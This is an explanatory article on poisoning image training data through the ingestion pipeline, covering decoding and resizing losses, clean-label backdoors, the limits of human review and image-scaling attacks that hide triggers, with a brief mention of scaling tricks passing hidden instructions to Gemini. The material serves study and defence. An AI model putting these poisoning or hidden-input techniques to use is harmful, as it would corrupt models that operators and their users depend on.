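# Data poisoning through the image input pipeline: decoding, format conversion and data cleaning

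## From image file to training array

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to make a model trained on it misbehave in a way the attacker wants. Before training, software downloads each image file, decodes it into numbers, sometimes rotates or recolours it, shrinks it, often saves it again, and discards it if it looks broken or redundant. These steps form the ingestion pipeline. Nearly every step loses information, so the picture a person approves can differ from the numbers the model learns from. Some attacks depend on that difference, but the same losses can also erase an attacker's alteration before training starts.

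### One photograph, step by step

Suppose someone posts a phone photograph of a dog, a JPEG file of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels. The photographer held the phone upright, but the phone stored the pixels in landscape order and added an orientation tag to the file's EXIF data, the metadata that cameras store in image files.

Collection usually begins with a web address. For *Nucleus-Image* (2026), an image generator, the Nucleus AI Team crawled public web sources and dropped dead links and responses that were not images. The team also computed each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. Downloading does not change the file's bytes, but it loses most of the page around the image, and the same address may serve different bytes next month.

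The next step is to decode the file. A JPEG holds compressed coefficients for small blocks of the picture, and *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) lists the steps that turn them back into pixels: unpacking the bytes, rescaling the coefficients, running an inverse cosine transform and converting the colours. The colours need converting because JPEG files normally store a brightness value and two colour-difference values (YCbCr), while most models take red, green and blue (RGB). YCbCr and RGB are both colour spaces, or rules for representing colour as numbers. Decoding discards the file's internal structure and rounds every value, usually to a whole number from 0 to 255. For the dog picture, that leaves about 36.6 million numbers. Their values depend slightly on the software. *SysNoise* (2023) found that three common libraries, OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg, produce different RGB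 arrays from the same JPEG.

Pipelines differ in how much they check at this point. The Nucleus team rejected files that failed to decode or whose declared type disagreed with the file header. The standard folder loader in torchvision, the PyTorch framework's image library, selects files by extension alone, as PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.folder* shows. It then opens each file and converts it to RGB.

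That loader has no rotation step, so it ignores the dog photo's orientation tag. Browsers rotate images by their EXIF data by default, according to MDN's *image-orientation CSS property*, so a person sees the dog upright. PyTorch's newer decoding function can rotate images too, but its *decode_image* page lists this option as off by default. With either PyTorch default, the model gets a dog lying on its side. The Nucleus team corrected the orientation during cleaning. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on another image generator, instead describes a filter that removes images whose EXIF data indicate significant rotation or flipping, so this dog might never reach the model.

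Unlike a JPEG, a PNG file may carry an alpha channel, a fourth value per pixel for its opacity. Models that take RGB input cannot use this channel. vLLM, a library for running trained models, includes a function that pastes a transparent image onto a background, which is white unless the caller chooses another colour. The torchvision loader does not specify a background. In *What is impact on the image embedding result*, githubusersel, a user of the OpenCLIP project, asked about a converter that drops the alpha channel. The only reply recommended pasting the image onto a background and added that the right colour depends on the image.

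Resizing loses far more than any earlier step. PyPI's *img2dataset* page documents a downloader that people have used to fetch billions of images, and its defaults shrink each picture to fit a 256 by 256 square with a white border. The dog image's long side shrinks by a factor of 15.75, leaving the short side at 192 pixels, so each remaining pixel stands for about 248 original ones. The Nucleus team cropped from the centre, which removes the edges. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), a study of plankton, squeezes every image into a 128 by 128 square without padding, which discards its proportions, and converts any colour image to a single brightness channel. An image-scaling attack exploits resizing by altering an image so that it shows different content after it is shrunk.

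The downloader then re-encodes the shrunken copy as a JPEG, by default at quality 95. This discards fine detail a second time but saves disk space. The downloader's PyPI page lists 29.9 gigabytes for a million such JPEGs, compared with 97.7 gigabytes for the same images as tightly compressed but lossless PNGs.

Filters discard whole images. The Nucleus team removed images that were nearly monochrome, extreme in shape, unsafe, heavily watermarked or severely blurred. Exact matching by hash typically removed another 3–5% of records. Near-duplicate matching removed about 8% more, using a perceptual hash, a fingerprint meant to stay nearly the same for images that look alike. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026), on data for image generators, describes a similar set of filters, with a minimum of 256² pixels in total and a test for excessive JPEG compression. These filters target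 bad or repeated images and aren't designed to catch a malicious image that is sharp, large and unique.

In the last step, normalisation, software divides each value by 255, subtracts a mean and divides by a spread. With both set to 0.5, a pixel value of 200 becomes about 0.57. This step need not lose much information, but *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (Li, Dakkak and colleagues, 2019) found that normalising before or after the change from whole numbers to decimals alters the result. The paper also describes a cruder mismatch in colour order. OpenCV uses blue-green-red by default and most frameworks expect red-green-blue, so a pipeline that doesn't convert between them swaps red and blue. The program still runs but some predictions are wrong, which Li and colleagues call a "silent error".

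The dog ends as 196,608 numbers, border included.

### Three things called "the image"

People use "the image" to mean the file's bytes, the displayed image (what a person sees when a viewer or browser opens the file) or the training array (the grid of numbers the model receives after decoding, conversion and resizing). If *b* is the file, *V* the viewer and *P* the pipeline, then the displayed image is *V(b)* and the training array is *P(b)*. *V* and *P* are different programs, usually by different authors, and nothing guarantees that they process the same bytes in the same way.

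Simple examples show that a file's bytes, the displayed image and the training array are distinct. Two copies of the dog photograph that differ only in their orientation tag have different hashes, and a browser shows them at different angles, but a loader that ignores the tag produces identical arrays. If two loaders open the same copy and only one reads the tag, the hash and displayed image are the same, but the arrays differ by a ninety-degree rotation. Saving a picture again in a lossless format changes the bytes but not the pixels.

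So a check on one is evidence about the others only if someone has tied them together.

| Check | What it examines | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash of the download | The file's bytes | The displayed image and the training array, which depend on the software that opens the file |
| A person looking in a browser | The displayed image | The training array |
| Blur or safety filter run before cropping | A decoded array, often at another size | The training array after the final crop and resize |
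| Perceptual hash | A heavily reduced version of the picture | Detail that the reduction removes |

The img2dataset tool records the hash of the raw download by default and then stores a resized, re-encoded copy. The recorded hash is therefore correct for the download but does not match the file on disk.

Such a gap arose by accident in *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (Hill, 2026), which compared pictures before and after commercial AI systems had processed them. The original loading code ignored orientation tags, so 28 of the 100 images in one experiment were sideways relative to their references. Hill had to retract two other experiments built on one such photograph. Gemini had turned the photograph upright, which looked like an inversion of its brightness. Code review and unit tests missed the fault, and the headline detection score on the 100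 images barely differed, at 0.9998 with the bug and 1.0000 without it. Hill found the fault only by looking at the pictures while preparing a figure. An attacker trying to hide a mismatch would presumably choose one less visible than a quarter turn.

### What poisoning does to a classifier

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of an attacker who wants an image classifier to label military jets as civilian airliners on command. The attacker pastes a small magenta square onto some of the training images and changes their labels to "airliner". The model learns to associate the square with that label. It still recognises an ordinary jet, but it labels a jet with the square as an airliner.

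The altered training pictures are called poisoned images, and the square is the trigger. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when an input carries the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. If the model labels 980 of 1,000 jets with the square as airliners, the rate is 98%. Esfandiari and colleagues cite attacks that reach roughly that rate by altering as little as 0.1% of a dataset, or 100 images in 100,000. An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because its pictures do not carry the trigger.

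*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) writes the same idea as a formula. The attacker picks a fraction ρ of the training examples and replaces each pair (*x*, *y*) of image and label with (*x* + η(*x*), *t*), where η(*x*) is the alteration and *t* the target label. Because *x* is already an array with channels, height and width, the formula leaves out the file and the software that reads it. An attacker who can only supply a file has a harder problem, since the alteration has to be present in *P(b)*, after every step above has run. A success rate measured only on arrays may therefore not hold when the same alteration arrives as a file.

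In the magenta example, a reviewer could notice fighter jets labeled "airliner". Clean-label poisoning is harder to spot this way because each altered image keeps a label that looks correct to a person. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term slightly differently in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, as poisoning in which the attacker does not control the labels. An attack can meet NIST's definition without meeting the first one. For example, someone who takes over a web address can replace a picture but not its caption, and the new picture may plainly contradict the old caption.

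Poisoning also differs from what NIST calls an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters an input at test time and leaves the model, trained on sound data, unchanged. Poisoning changes the model, and a backdoor stays there until someone removes it. NIST points out that a backdoor attacker needs access both to the training data, to plant the trigger, and to later inputs, to present it again. The trigger may then have to survive both the training and deployment pipelines, which do not always match.

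### What the attacker controls and knows

An attacker with the narrowest kind of access controls only the images served at some web addresses. Many large datasets are published as lists of addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who knows the public list and can take over some addresses, for instance by buying expired domains, but cannot edit captions or add entries. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 of its 400 million images. Earlier work had found that share sufficient for some attacks, but it assumed that the attacker also controlled the captions. The $60 figure is therefore stronger evidence that access is cheap than that a backdoor would work.

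An attacker who contributes a file can choose its bytes freely but is less certain that anyone will collect it. *3S-Attack* (2025) describes an attacker who publishes poisoned images online and waits for someone to collect them. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) adds third-party uploads and crowdsourced annotation as other ways to deliver poisoned data, and assumes that the victim filters suspicious samples when they arrive.

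An attacker is in the strongest position when it controls a whole released dataset. A collection or labelling company can set the labels as well as the pictures. It can also supply images at their final size, so that the buyer's resizing step doesn't change them, and provide hashes that match its poisoned files.

Attackers also differ in how much they know. NIST grades them from white-box, with full knowledge of the training data and model, to black-box, with little or none. For attacks through image files, the relevant knowledge is of the pipeline: which decoder it uses, what size it resizes images to and by which method, and whether it rotates them. An attacker who knows nothing about the model can still guess many of these settings, because the defaults of popular tools are public, but the guess fails if the operator has changed them. Some attacks need less of this knowledge than others.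 A large magenta square would survive most reasonable pipelines, whereas an image-scaling attack depends on exactly how the pipeline shrinks the image.

Whether a poisoned image gets through a given pipeline and still works turns on four questions:

1. Does the reviewer see the training array, or only a displayed image that may differ from it?
2. Does the alteration survive conversion, including resizing and re-encoding?
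3. Does the filter notice it, given that most filters look for poor quality and duplicates?
4. Is the file the one that was checked, or has someone replaced it since?

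## What human review can and cannot catch

A common safeguard against bad training images is to have people look at them. As a defence against poisoning, this rests on three premises:

1. The reviewer's screen shows what the model will receive.
2. People notice the changes that matter to a model.
3. Reviewers inspect enough images.

The first premise is false for the photograph of the dog, because a browser shows it upright and some loaders pass it to the model sideways. The second and third premises can be false even when the screen shows exactly the array that the model trains on.

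### Imperceptible and hidden changes

Suppose an attacker turns the file *b* into *b′*. An imperceptible change appears in the displayed image *V(b′)*, but is too faint or too natural-looking for the viewer to notice. A hidden change appears in the training array *P(b′)* but not in *V(b′)*, so the viewer never sees it.

A change does not have to be small to go unnoticed. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) blended a company's logo into the training pictures of an image generator, matching the style of each picture. Models trained on these pictures then added the logo to their own output without being prompted for it. The logo was visible in the training pictures, and a reviewer who knew to look for it could have found it.

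Reviewers can expose an imperceptible change by zooming in, raising the contrast or comparing the picture with a trusted original. These methods don't reveal a hidden change unless someone displays the training array itself. Studies of human viewers therefore need to be grouped by the kind of change they test. The participant study of AlphaDog, an attack through the alpha channel, tests a hidden change, so it is poor evidence of how observant people are.

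Whether a reviewer can catch a change can also depend on how the image is displayed. A faint pattern of alternating pixels is present on screen at full size, but shrinking the image to a thumbnail averages it away, so a reviewer looking only at thumbnails cannot see it.

### How a faint change can steer training

People recognise a dog by its shapes and large areas of colour. Changing each pixel value by a few levels on the 0 to 255 scale leaves those intact, and any change a reviewer notices tends to look like camera noise or mild JPEG damage.

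Neural networks consist largely of weighted sums, in which many tiny contributions can add up. An RGB image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a toy model might multiply each one by +1 or −1 and add the results. Shifting every value by one level, up if its weight is +1 and down if its weight is −1, moves the total by 150,528. If the shifts go in random directions, most cancel, and the total typically moves by about 388, the square root of 150,528. A person would be unlikely to notice either change. Real networks are far more complicated, but they too can respond strongly to one faint pattern and hardly at all to another of the same size.

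*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a pattern stands out from the ordinary variation between photographs. The measure is proportional to δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where δ is the pattern and Σ is the covariance of clean images, which records how their pixel values vary together. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a pattern that runs against this tendency scores highly even when it is faint. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, a regular pattern chosen on this principle gave an attack success rate of 95.72%, compared with 0.64% for random noise within the same pixel limit.

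In clean-label poisoning, the attacker also has to get the model to learn a pattern it doesn't need for predicting the label. When a fighter jet with a magenta square is labeled "airliner", only the square accounts for the label, so training strongly favors learning it. If the attacker instead adds the square to real airliners and leaves their labels alone, the model can predict the label from the airliner and ignore the square. The pattern therefore has to be easy for the model to learn alongside the airliner.

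### Clean-label attacks since 2018

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues named clean-label attacks in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). Their attack used no trigger and targeted one chosen test picture, for example a fish that the attacker wants the model to classify as a dog. They altered a picture of a dog so that the network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of the fish, while its pixels stayed close to the original. A labeller still sees a dog and labels it "dog". A model trained on this picture learns to associate the fish-like representation with "dog", so it tends to classify the fish as a dog too.

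One altered picture was enough in all 1,099 trials, and the success rate was still 100% when no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. But the setting strongly favoured the attacker. Only the network's last layer was retrained, and it had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit almost anything. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% is not generally attainable. When they retrained the whole network, they needed about 50 altered pictures, with some of the target picture blended in, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

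*MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from random starting weights. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues then made such attacks fast enough to use on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million training photographs. Their method took less than four hours, compared with the more than 500 days on one graphics processor that they estimated the MetaPoison method would need.

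A network learns through many small corrections to its weights, each computed from a batch of pictures. Geiping and colleagues altered correctly labelled pictures so that their combined correction was similar in direction to the one the target picture would produce if it had the wrong label. Training on the altered pictures therefore pushes the model towards the attacker's desired mistake, even though the dataset doesn't contain the mislabelled target.

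The attack reliably compromised a standard network when 0.1% of ImageNet's images were altered by at most 8 levels per pixel value. With 0.05% of the images altered and the same limit, it succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18, a smaller network. Results were weaker against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose model the researchers could not inspect. With 0.1% of the images altered by up to 32 levels per pixel value, the wrong label came first in one run out of five, though it was among the top five guesses in every run.

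Geiping and colleagues describe a scenario in which a person checks the entire training set and the poisoned images pass. They assume the images would pass because the pixel changes are limited, and did not test this on people.

By 2026, much smaller budgets were enough, at least on small pictures. The regular pattern that Yang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reached its 95.72% with 20 altered images out of 50,000 (0.04%) and a limit of 10 levels. A single altered image gave 74.41%. The result depends on the model, and a small vision transformer trained from scratch reached only 35.77% with 20 altered images. These percentages are not directly comparable with those from 2020, because Yang and colleagues measured a backdoor meant to work on any picture carrying the trigger, whereas Geiping and colleagues targeted one picture at a time.

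On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same attack reached 83.76% with 520 altered images out of 129,395 and a limit of 16 levels per pixel. Those images were 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class, so anyone browsing that class would encounter the pattern repeatedly. The pixel limit alone doesn't determine whether they would notice it, because a change of 16 levels, about 6% of the brightness range, might disappear in grass but show up in a clear sky.

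### The human inspection test

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) tested whether people could spot images altered by their backdoor attack. Its trigger is a slight warp of the whole image, chosen because they believed that people are bad at noticing small geometric distortions. They mixed 25 pictures of German traffic signs with an altered copy of each. Forty people first learned how the attack works and what its traces look like, then judged whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine. This gave 2,000 answers for each attack tested.

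The score is the percentage of wrong answers. Zero means that people caught every altered picture and never rejected a genuine one. Random guessing would give a score of about 50, which is roughly the best an attacker can hope for, so a score of 28 is more than halfway to the attacker's best result.

With the warp, people missed 38.6% of the altered pictures and wrongly rejected 17.4% of the genuine ones, an average error rate of 28.0%. Clues such as a round sign that was not quite round helped them catch about 61% of the altered signs. Nguyen and Tran's conclusion that people cannot detect the warp is therefore too strong. The average error rate for a visible patch was 7.4%, so people are good at catching that kind of trigger when they know to look for it.

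In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) used the same design to test a trigger built to survive compression. The trigger scored 52.4, against 8.3 for a visible patch. In a test with 2,000 independent answers, guessing alone would usually score within about two points of 50, so 52.4 is close to chance and does not mean the trigger is "more than invisible". The researchers report one score per attack, without separate rates for misses and false alarms.

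Error rates in human inspection tests should be compared with the rate expected from guessing, which depends on the test's design. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) poisoned pictures that an image generator had made to enlarge small datasets. Their attack success rate averaged 71.74% across six datasets, with a fifth of the target class poisoned. They also asked 20 briefed people to pick the one poisoned picture out of five. The participants were wrong 80.22% of the time, about what guessing would produce (80%).

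| Trigger | Task | Wrong answers if guessing | Wrong answers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch, Nguyen and Tran | Judge each picture | 50% | 7.4% |
| Warp, Nguyen and Tran | Judge each picture | 50% | 28.0% |
| Visible patch, Li, Chen and Chen | Judge each picture | 50% | 8.3% |
| Compression-based, Li, Chen and Chen | Judge each picture | 50% | 52.4% |
| Generated pictures, Xiang and colleagues | Pick one of five | 80% | 80.22% |

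Real reviewers have a harder job than the participants in the traffic-sign test. The participants knew about the attack, half of their pictures were altered, and they could compare each altered sign with its original because both were in the set. A reviewer of scraped data usually has no original to compare against and no particular reason to suspect poisoning.

A small trial with text gives some idea of how well people find poison when it is rarer. In *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), six doctoral students in machine learning searched 100 sentences, one of them poisoned, without a time limit. Only two found it, although all six had read the paper carefully. The researchers decline to draw conclusions from so few people and note that even one in 100 is an artificially high rate of poison.

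A change that people miss can still leave statistical traces. Li, Chen and Chen trained a simple detector on the frequency content of images, which describes how much fine and coarse detail they contain. It separated images with their trigger from clean ones with 71.0% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But they trained the detector on examples of that same trigger, which a defender would rarely have.

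### How many images to inspect

Suppose a dataset of a million images contains 100 poisoned ones, and a reviewer who never makes a mistake inspects 1,000 images chosen at random. Each image has a 99.99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 1,000 are clean is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. The reviewer therefore has only about a 9.5% chance of finding at least one poisoned image.

For a sample this small, the chance of including a poisoned image depends on the poisoned share and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues estimated the cost of poisoning the same share, 0.01%, of LAION-400M. With that share poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 images from that far larger dataset would also include at least one poisoned image about 9.5% of the time.

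The reviewer would need to inspect about 29,500 images to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 poisoned images. At five seconds each, that takes 41 hours and finds only about three of them on average. A random check can show that the dataset contains poisoned images, but someone then has to find the other 97 or so.

A random sample is more likely to include a poisoned image when the attack needs to poison a larger share of the dataset. A sample of 1,000 images would include at least one about 98% of the time for the ImageNet subset that Yang and colleagues poisoned, and about 63% of the time at the 0.1% poisoning budget of Geiping and colleagues. The chance is about 33% for the 20 altered images in CIFAR-10 and 2% for the single altered image. The reviewer still has to recognise the poisoned image, and with the miss rate from the traffic-sign test, the 9.5% chance in the first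 example falls to about 6%.

A reviewer who inspects every image avoids the sampling problem but still makes errors. If the error rates that Nguyen and Tran measured for the warp held for all million images, the reviewer would spend about 1,400 hours, catch 61 of the 100 poisoned images and reject about 174,000 good ones. Only about one rejection in 2,800 would be correct. A reviewer who rarely sees a poisoned image would probably become less willing to reject images, and so would raise fewer false alarms but miss more poisoned images.

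## Images that change when they are shrunk

Image-scaling attacks alter an image so that its harmful content appears only after the pipeline shrinks it. Even a reviewer who inspected every original image without error could therefore approve a poisoned one.

### How software shrinks a picture

When software shrinks an image, it computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the pixels in a window around the matching spot in the original. The rule that sets the weights is called the kernel. Nearest-neighbour scaling puts all the weight on one pixel, bilinear scaling divides it among the four closest pixels, and area averaging weights every pixel in the window equally.

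The window then moves by a step equal to the old size divided by the new size. If the step is longer than the window is wide, the pixels in between get no weight. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, illustrate this with a row of nine pixels that bilinear scaling reduces to two. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old ones, and the second is a copy of the seventh, so the other six have no effect on the result.

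Suppose a pipeline shrinks an image from 1,792 by 1,792 pixels to 224 by 224, a factor of eight in each direction. Each new pixel then replaces a block of 64 old ones.

| Method | Window width in pixels | Pixels read per block of 64 | Share of the picture that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Bilinear without smoothing | 2 | at most 4 | at most 6.3% |
| Bicubic without smoothing | 4 | at most 16 | at most 25% |
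| Area averaging | 8 | 64 | 100% |

Suppose one pixel in a block of 64 is darkened to 40 and the rest are light grey, with a value of 200. If nearest-neighbour scaling reads the dark pixel, the new pixel is 40 and the other 63 have no effect. If bilinear scaling reads it with three others at equal weight, the new pixel is 160. Area averaging gives 197.5, which is too close to 200 to notice.

The counts in the table are maximums because the number of pixels used depends on where the window lands. In an eightfold reduction, OpenCV centres the window between pixels, so four pixels each get a weight of a quarter. TensorFlow, in the version that Quiring, Klein and colleagues examined, centred it on one pixel and gave the neighbours a weight of zero. They found that TensorFlow's bilinear method became nearest-neighbour scaling at every whole-number ratio and that OpenCV's did so at odd ones, so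 an operator could select bilinear scaling and unknowingly get nearest-neighbour.

Smoothing also matters. A library can smooth an image by widening the window as the reduction grows, so that no pixel falls between two windows. Pillow did this for every method examined except nearest-neighbour, while OpenCV and TensorFlow kept their bilinear and bicubic windows at two and four pixels respectively, regardless of image size.

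### Two conditions and their root cause

Call the harmless picture the source and the picture meant for the model the target. The attack has to meet two conditions:

1. The altered large image resembles the source.
2. The altered image, once shrunk, resembles the target.

Each condition is easy to meet alone, the first with an untouched copy of the source and the second with an enlarged copy of the target. An image can meet both only if a small share of its pixels determines what the shrunken version looks like. In the eightfold example with nearest-neighbour scaling, 50,176 of the 3.2 million pixels fully determine the shrunken image. An attacker can set those pixels to match the target while the other 98.4% still show the source.

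Quiring, Klein and colleagues traced the weakness to how the scaling ratio β (image size divided by output size) compares with the kernel width σ. For a square image, the share of pixels that affect the output is at most (σ/β)², which is one sixteenth when β = 8 and σ = 2. In their example, a cat hidden in another picture is invisible at β = 4 and σ = 1. It becomes visible if the kernel is widened to two pixels, or if the kernel stays at one pixel and the ratio is lowered to 1.3, where more than half the pixels affect the output. Any scaling method therefore has this weakness if the ratio is large enough relative to its kernel width, regardless of which library implements it.

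They tested both conditions on 600 pairs of ImageNet photographs, with ratios from 2 to 10. The attacks easily met the second condition, as a standard network recognised the target in every shrunken image except with Pillow's bilinear scaling, where the rate was 87%. Whether they met the first depended on the ratio and the library. Thirty-six people looked at attack images and reported what they saw. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most images with a ratio above 5 passed as the source. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, the participants spotted the hidden picture every time, because the attacker had to change so many pixels. Area averaging was even harder to attack, which makes it an obvious candidate for a defence.

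*Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (Kelly, Flanery and Chamon, 2024) used a situation closer to a real failure than the earlier study, whose participants were looking for objects in pictures. Its 78 participants, mostly computing students, were told that a classifier of cats and dogs was performing badly and were asked why. Every training picture they saw contained an attack with exaggerated traces. Most participants blamed the pictures, but only two said that someone had tampered with them, and five more mentioned noise. Others complained that the dogs had too many cat features, so some may have noticed the hidden animal without knowing what it meant.

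After explaining the attack, the researchers asked the same people to pick out three altered pictures from seven. On average, participants marked 57% of the altered pictures and 37% of the clean ones. About 40% of their answers were wrong, compared with roughly 50% for guessing and 28% for the briefed participants who judged warped traffic signs in Nguyen and Tran's test. The participants had little industry experience, and the traces were stronger than a careful attacker would leave. I put more weight on the first part of the study, where hardly anyone thought of tampering until they were told about it.

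Almost half of the participants said afterwards that they had considered an attack, but few had written this during the task.

### From a sheep picture to poisoned training data

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*. They noted that developers worried little about poisoning, expecting people to catch mislabelled pictures by eye. As a counterexample, they gave a 672-by-224-pixel picture of sheep that the Caffe framework squeezed to 224 by 224 before classifying it. The squeezed version showed a wolf, and the classifier labelled it "White Wolf". By default, Caffe used OpenCV's bilinear method, which reads only one pixel in three along a side when shrinking it by a factor of exactly three. The researchers offered a few such pictures as a proof of concept and did not train a model on any.

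Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, stated the two conditions as an optimisation problem, which let a computer produce the images. The default scaling methods of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch were all vulnerable, as were four commercial image-recognition services whose settings the researchers could not see. The researchers hid the same sheep in 935 pictures of other things. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for every picture, and Microsoft's Azure tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) described using the same effect to pass hidden instructions to Google's Gemini and other deployed systems, again by altering inputs rather than training data.

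Xiao, Chen and colleagues named poisoning as a likely use, but had no evidence that anyone had tried it. Quiring and Rieck (2020) reported the first experiments in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*. They used CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarged the images to 256 by 256 so that they could be scaled down. TensorFlow's bilinear scaling then shrank them back to 32 by 32 for the model.

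Their trigger was a black square in the lower-left corner. They added it to some training pictures, changed the labels of those pictures to a target class, and repeated the experiment with each of the ten classes as the target. With 5% of the training pictures altered, almost every test picture with the square received the target label, and accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. They then used scaling to hide the square, first in only the test pictures and then in the training pictures too. Neither step lowered the success rate. This is expected, because the model receives nearly the same small array whether or not the large picture shows the square.

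Two features of this experiment limit what it shows about human review. The scaling ratio was a whole number, so TensorFlow's bilinear method used only one pixel in 64, which is the easiest case for an attacker. Hiding the square also left the label unchanged, so a reviewer would see a clean picture of a truck wrongly labelled "bird". Quiring and Rieck also admit that the square left unusual noise in its corner, which is hard to miss in anything more than a quick check, and that 5% is a high poisoning rate. They did not try to find a more efficient trigger.

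Their clean-label variant deals with the label problem by building on a 2018 attack by Shafahi and colleagues, in which the attacker blends some of the target picture into correctly labelled ones. To make the model classify one particular dog as a cat, the attacker might use training pictures that are 70% cat and 30% dog, so where the cat has a pixel value of 100 and the dog 200, the mixture has 130. The label "cat" is correct, but a model trained on enough of these mixtures associates that dog with cats. At test time the attacker submits the dog photograph unchanged.

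In the original attack, a reviewer might notice a faint dog in the cat pictures. Quiring and Rieck used scaling to hide the dog, so that the large picture shows only a cat and the faint dog appears when the pipeline shrinks it. They tried 50 random pairs of classes. The attack succeeded more often when more pictures were altered, much as Shafahi and colleagues had found, and hiding the dog reduced its success only slightly. The traces were also fainter than those of the black square, because the change was weak and spread over the whole picture rather than concentrated in one corner. Quiring and Rieck compared the traces by eye and did not test whether other people noticed them.

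### Traffic signs

Reif, Stolz and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center and Radboud University applied the same idea to German traffic signs in *The Image Scaling Attack*. From a public collection of signs in 43 classes, they built a training set of 108,828 pictures, including rotated, cropped and recoloured copies. They enlarged the pictures to 800 by 800 pixels and used Pillow's nearest-neighbour method to shrink them to 64 by 64. This reduces each side by a factor of 12.5, so the smaller picture keeps only about one pixel in 156. A network trained on clean pictures classified 97.14% of 12,630 test signs correctly.

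The first of their three attacks hid a small yellow patch in training pictures and changed the labels to "100 km/h speed limit". The patch varied in shape, shade, size and position so that the model would also respond to a real sticker. With 5% of the pictures poisoned, the lowest share they tried, the model classified 99.03% of test signs with the patch as the speed limit and 97.08% of clean signs correctly. As in the CIFAR-10 experiment, a reviewer could still have caught the wrong labels.

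In a clean-label version, they hid a green rectangle only in pictures of the speed-limit sign and left every label unchanged. The success rate depended heavily on how many of that sign's pictures they altered.

| Share of the target class altered | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean signs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.85% | 96.47% |
| 10% | 79.26% | 96.50% |
| 30% | 93.46% | 95.66% |
| 50% | 99.81% | 97.03% |
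| 70% | 99.86% | 96.55% |

The speed-limit sign made up 3.3% of the training set, so 30% of its pictures is about 1% of the set, or about 1,080 pictures. A clean-label attacker normally has to choose between a trigger that the model learns easily and one that a reviewer overlooks. A solid green rectangle is about as easy to learn as a trigger can be, but image scaling hides it from the reviewer.

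The remaining attack used no trigger. The researchers made every picture of the priority-road sign shrink to a picture from one other class, and vice versa, again without changing the labels, so each label matched the large picture but not the small one. The trained model mistook priority-road signs for the other class 98.41% of the time and made the opposite mistake 99.58% of the time. The attack is conspicuous because overall accuracy on clean test signs fell to 84.94%. It also requires control of every picture in both classes, which an attacker who supplied the whole dataset would have. A buyer who set aside part of that dataset for testing would not see the drop in accuracy, because the test pictures would be swapped as well.

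The researchers also put real stickers on signs. A yellow sticker made the model trained with the yellow patch report the 100 km/h limit, while pink and green stickers had no effect on it. The researchers describe the result as reliable across lighting, angles and distances but give no success rate. The attacker has to get the hidden patch through the training pipeline's shrinking step, but can later show the trigger openly to a camera, whatever scaling method the car uses.

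The conditions in this study also favoured the attack. Reif (2024) explains in *The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification*, a longer report on the same experiments, that nearest-neighbour scaling made it feasible to alter so many pictures quickly. PyTorch's default at the time was Pillow's bilinear method, which reads every pixel. Reif also notes that the hidden picture stays invisible only if nobody displays the large one at too high a resolution, and the study did not measure what reviewers would see.

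Scaling can hide poison from people checking the training data for an object detector, which consists of pictures with a box drawn around each object. *TransCAB* (2022) used street scenes whose boxes were all correct at full size. When the images were shrunk, an extra person in a particular T-shirt appeared, with no box. The detector learned to treat anyone in that shirt as background. Altering 0.14% of the dataset was enough for a success rate above 90%.

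### What the attacker has to guess

All of these experiments assume that the attacker knows the scaling method and the output size. This is a modest assumption, because there are few common choices. Xiao, Chen and colleagues worked out the settings of the cloud services by trying 100 sizes, two libraries and three methods. They tested four combinations in each picture, so they needed only 150 requests. But a poisoner usually acts before the model exists, so they can't query it. They have to rely on an insider's knowledge, an earlier model from the same operator, or a guess based on published defaults.

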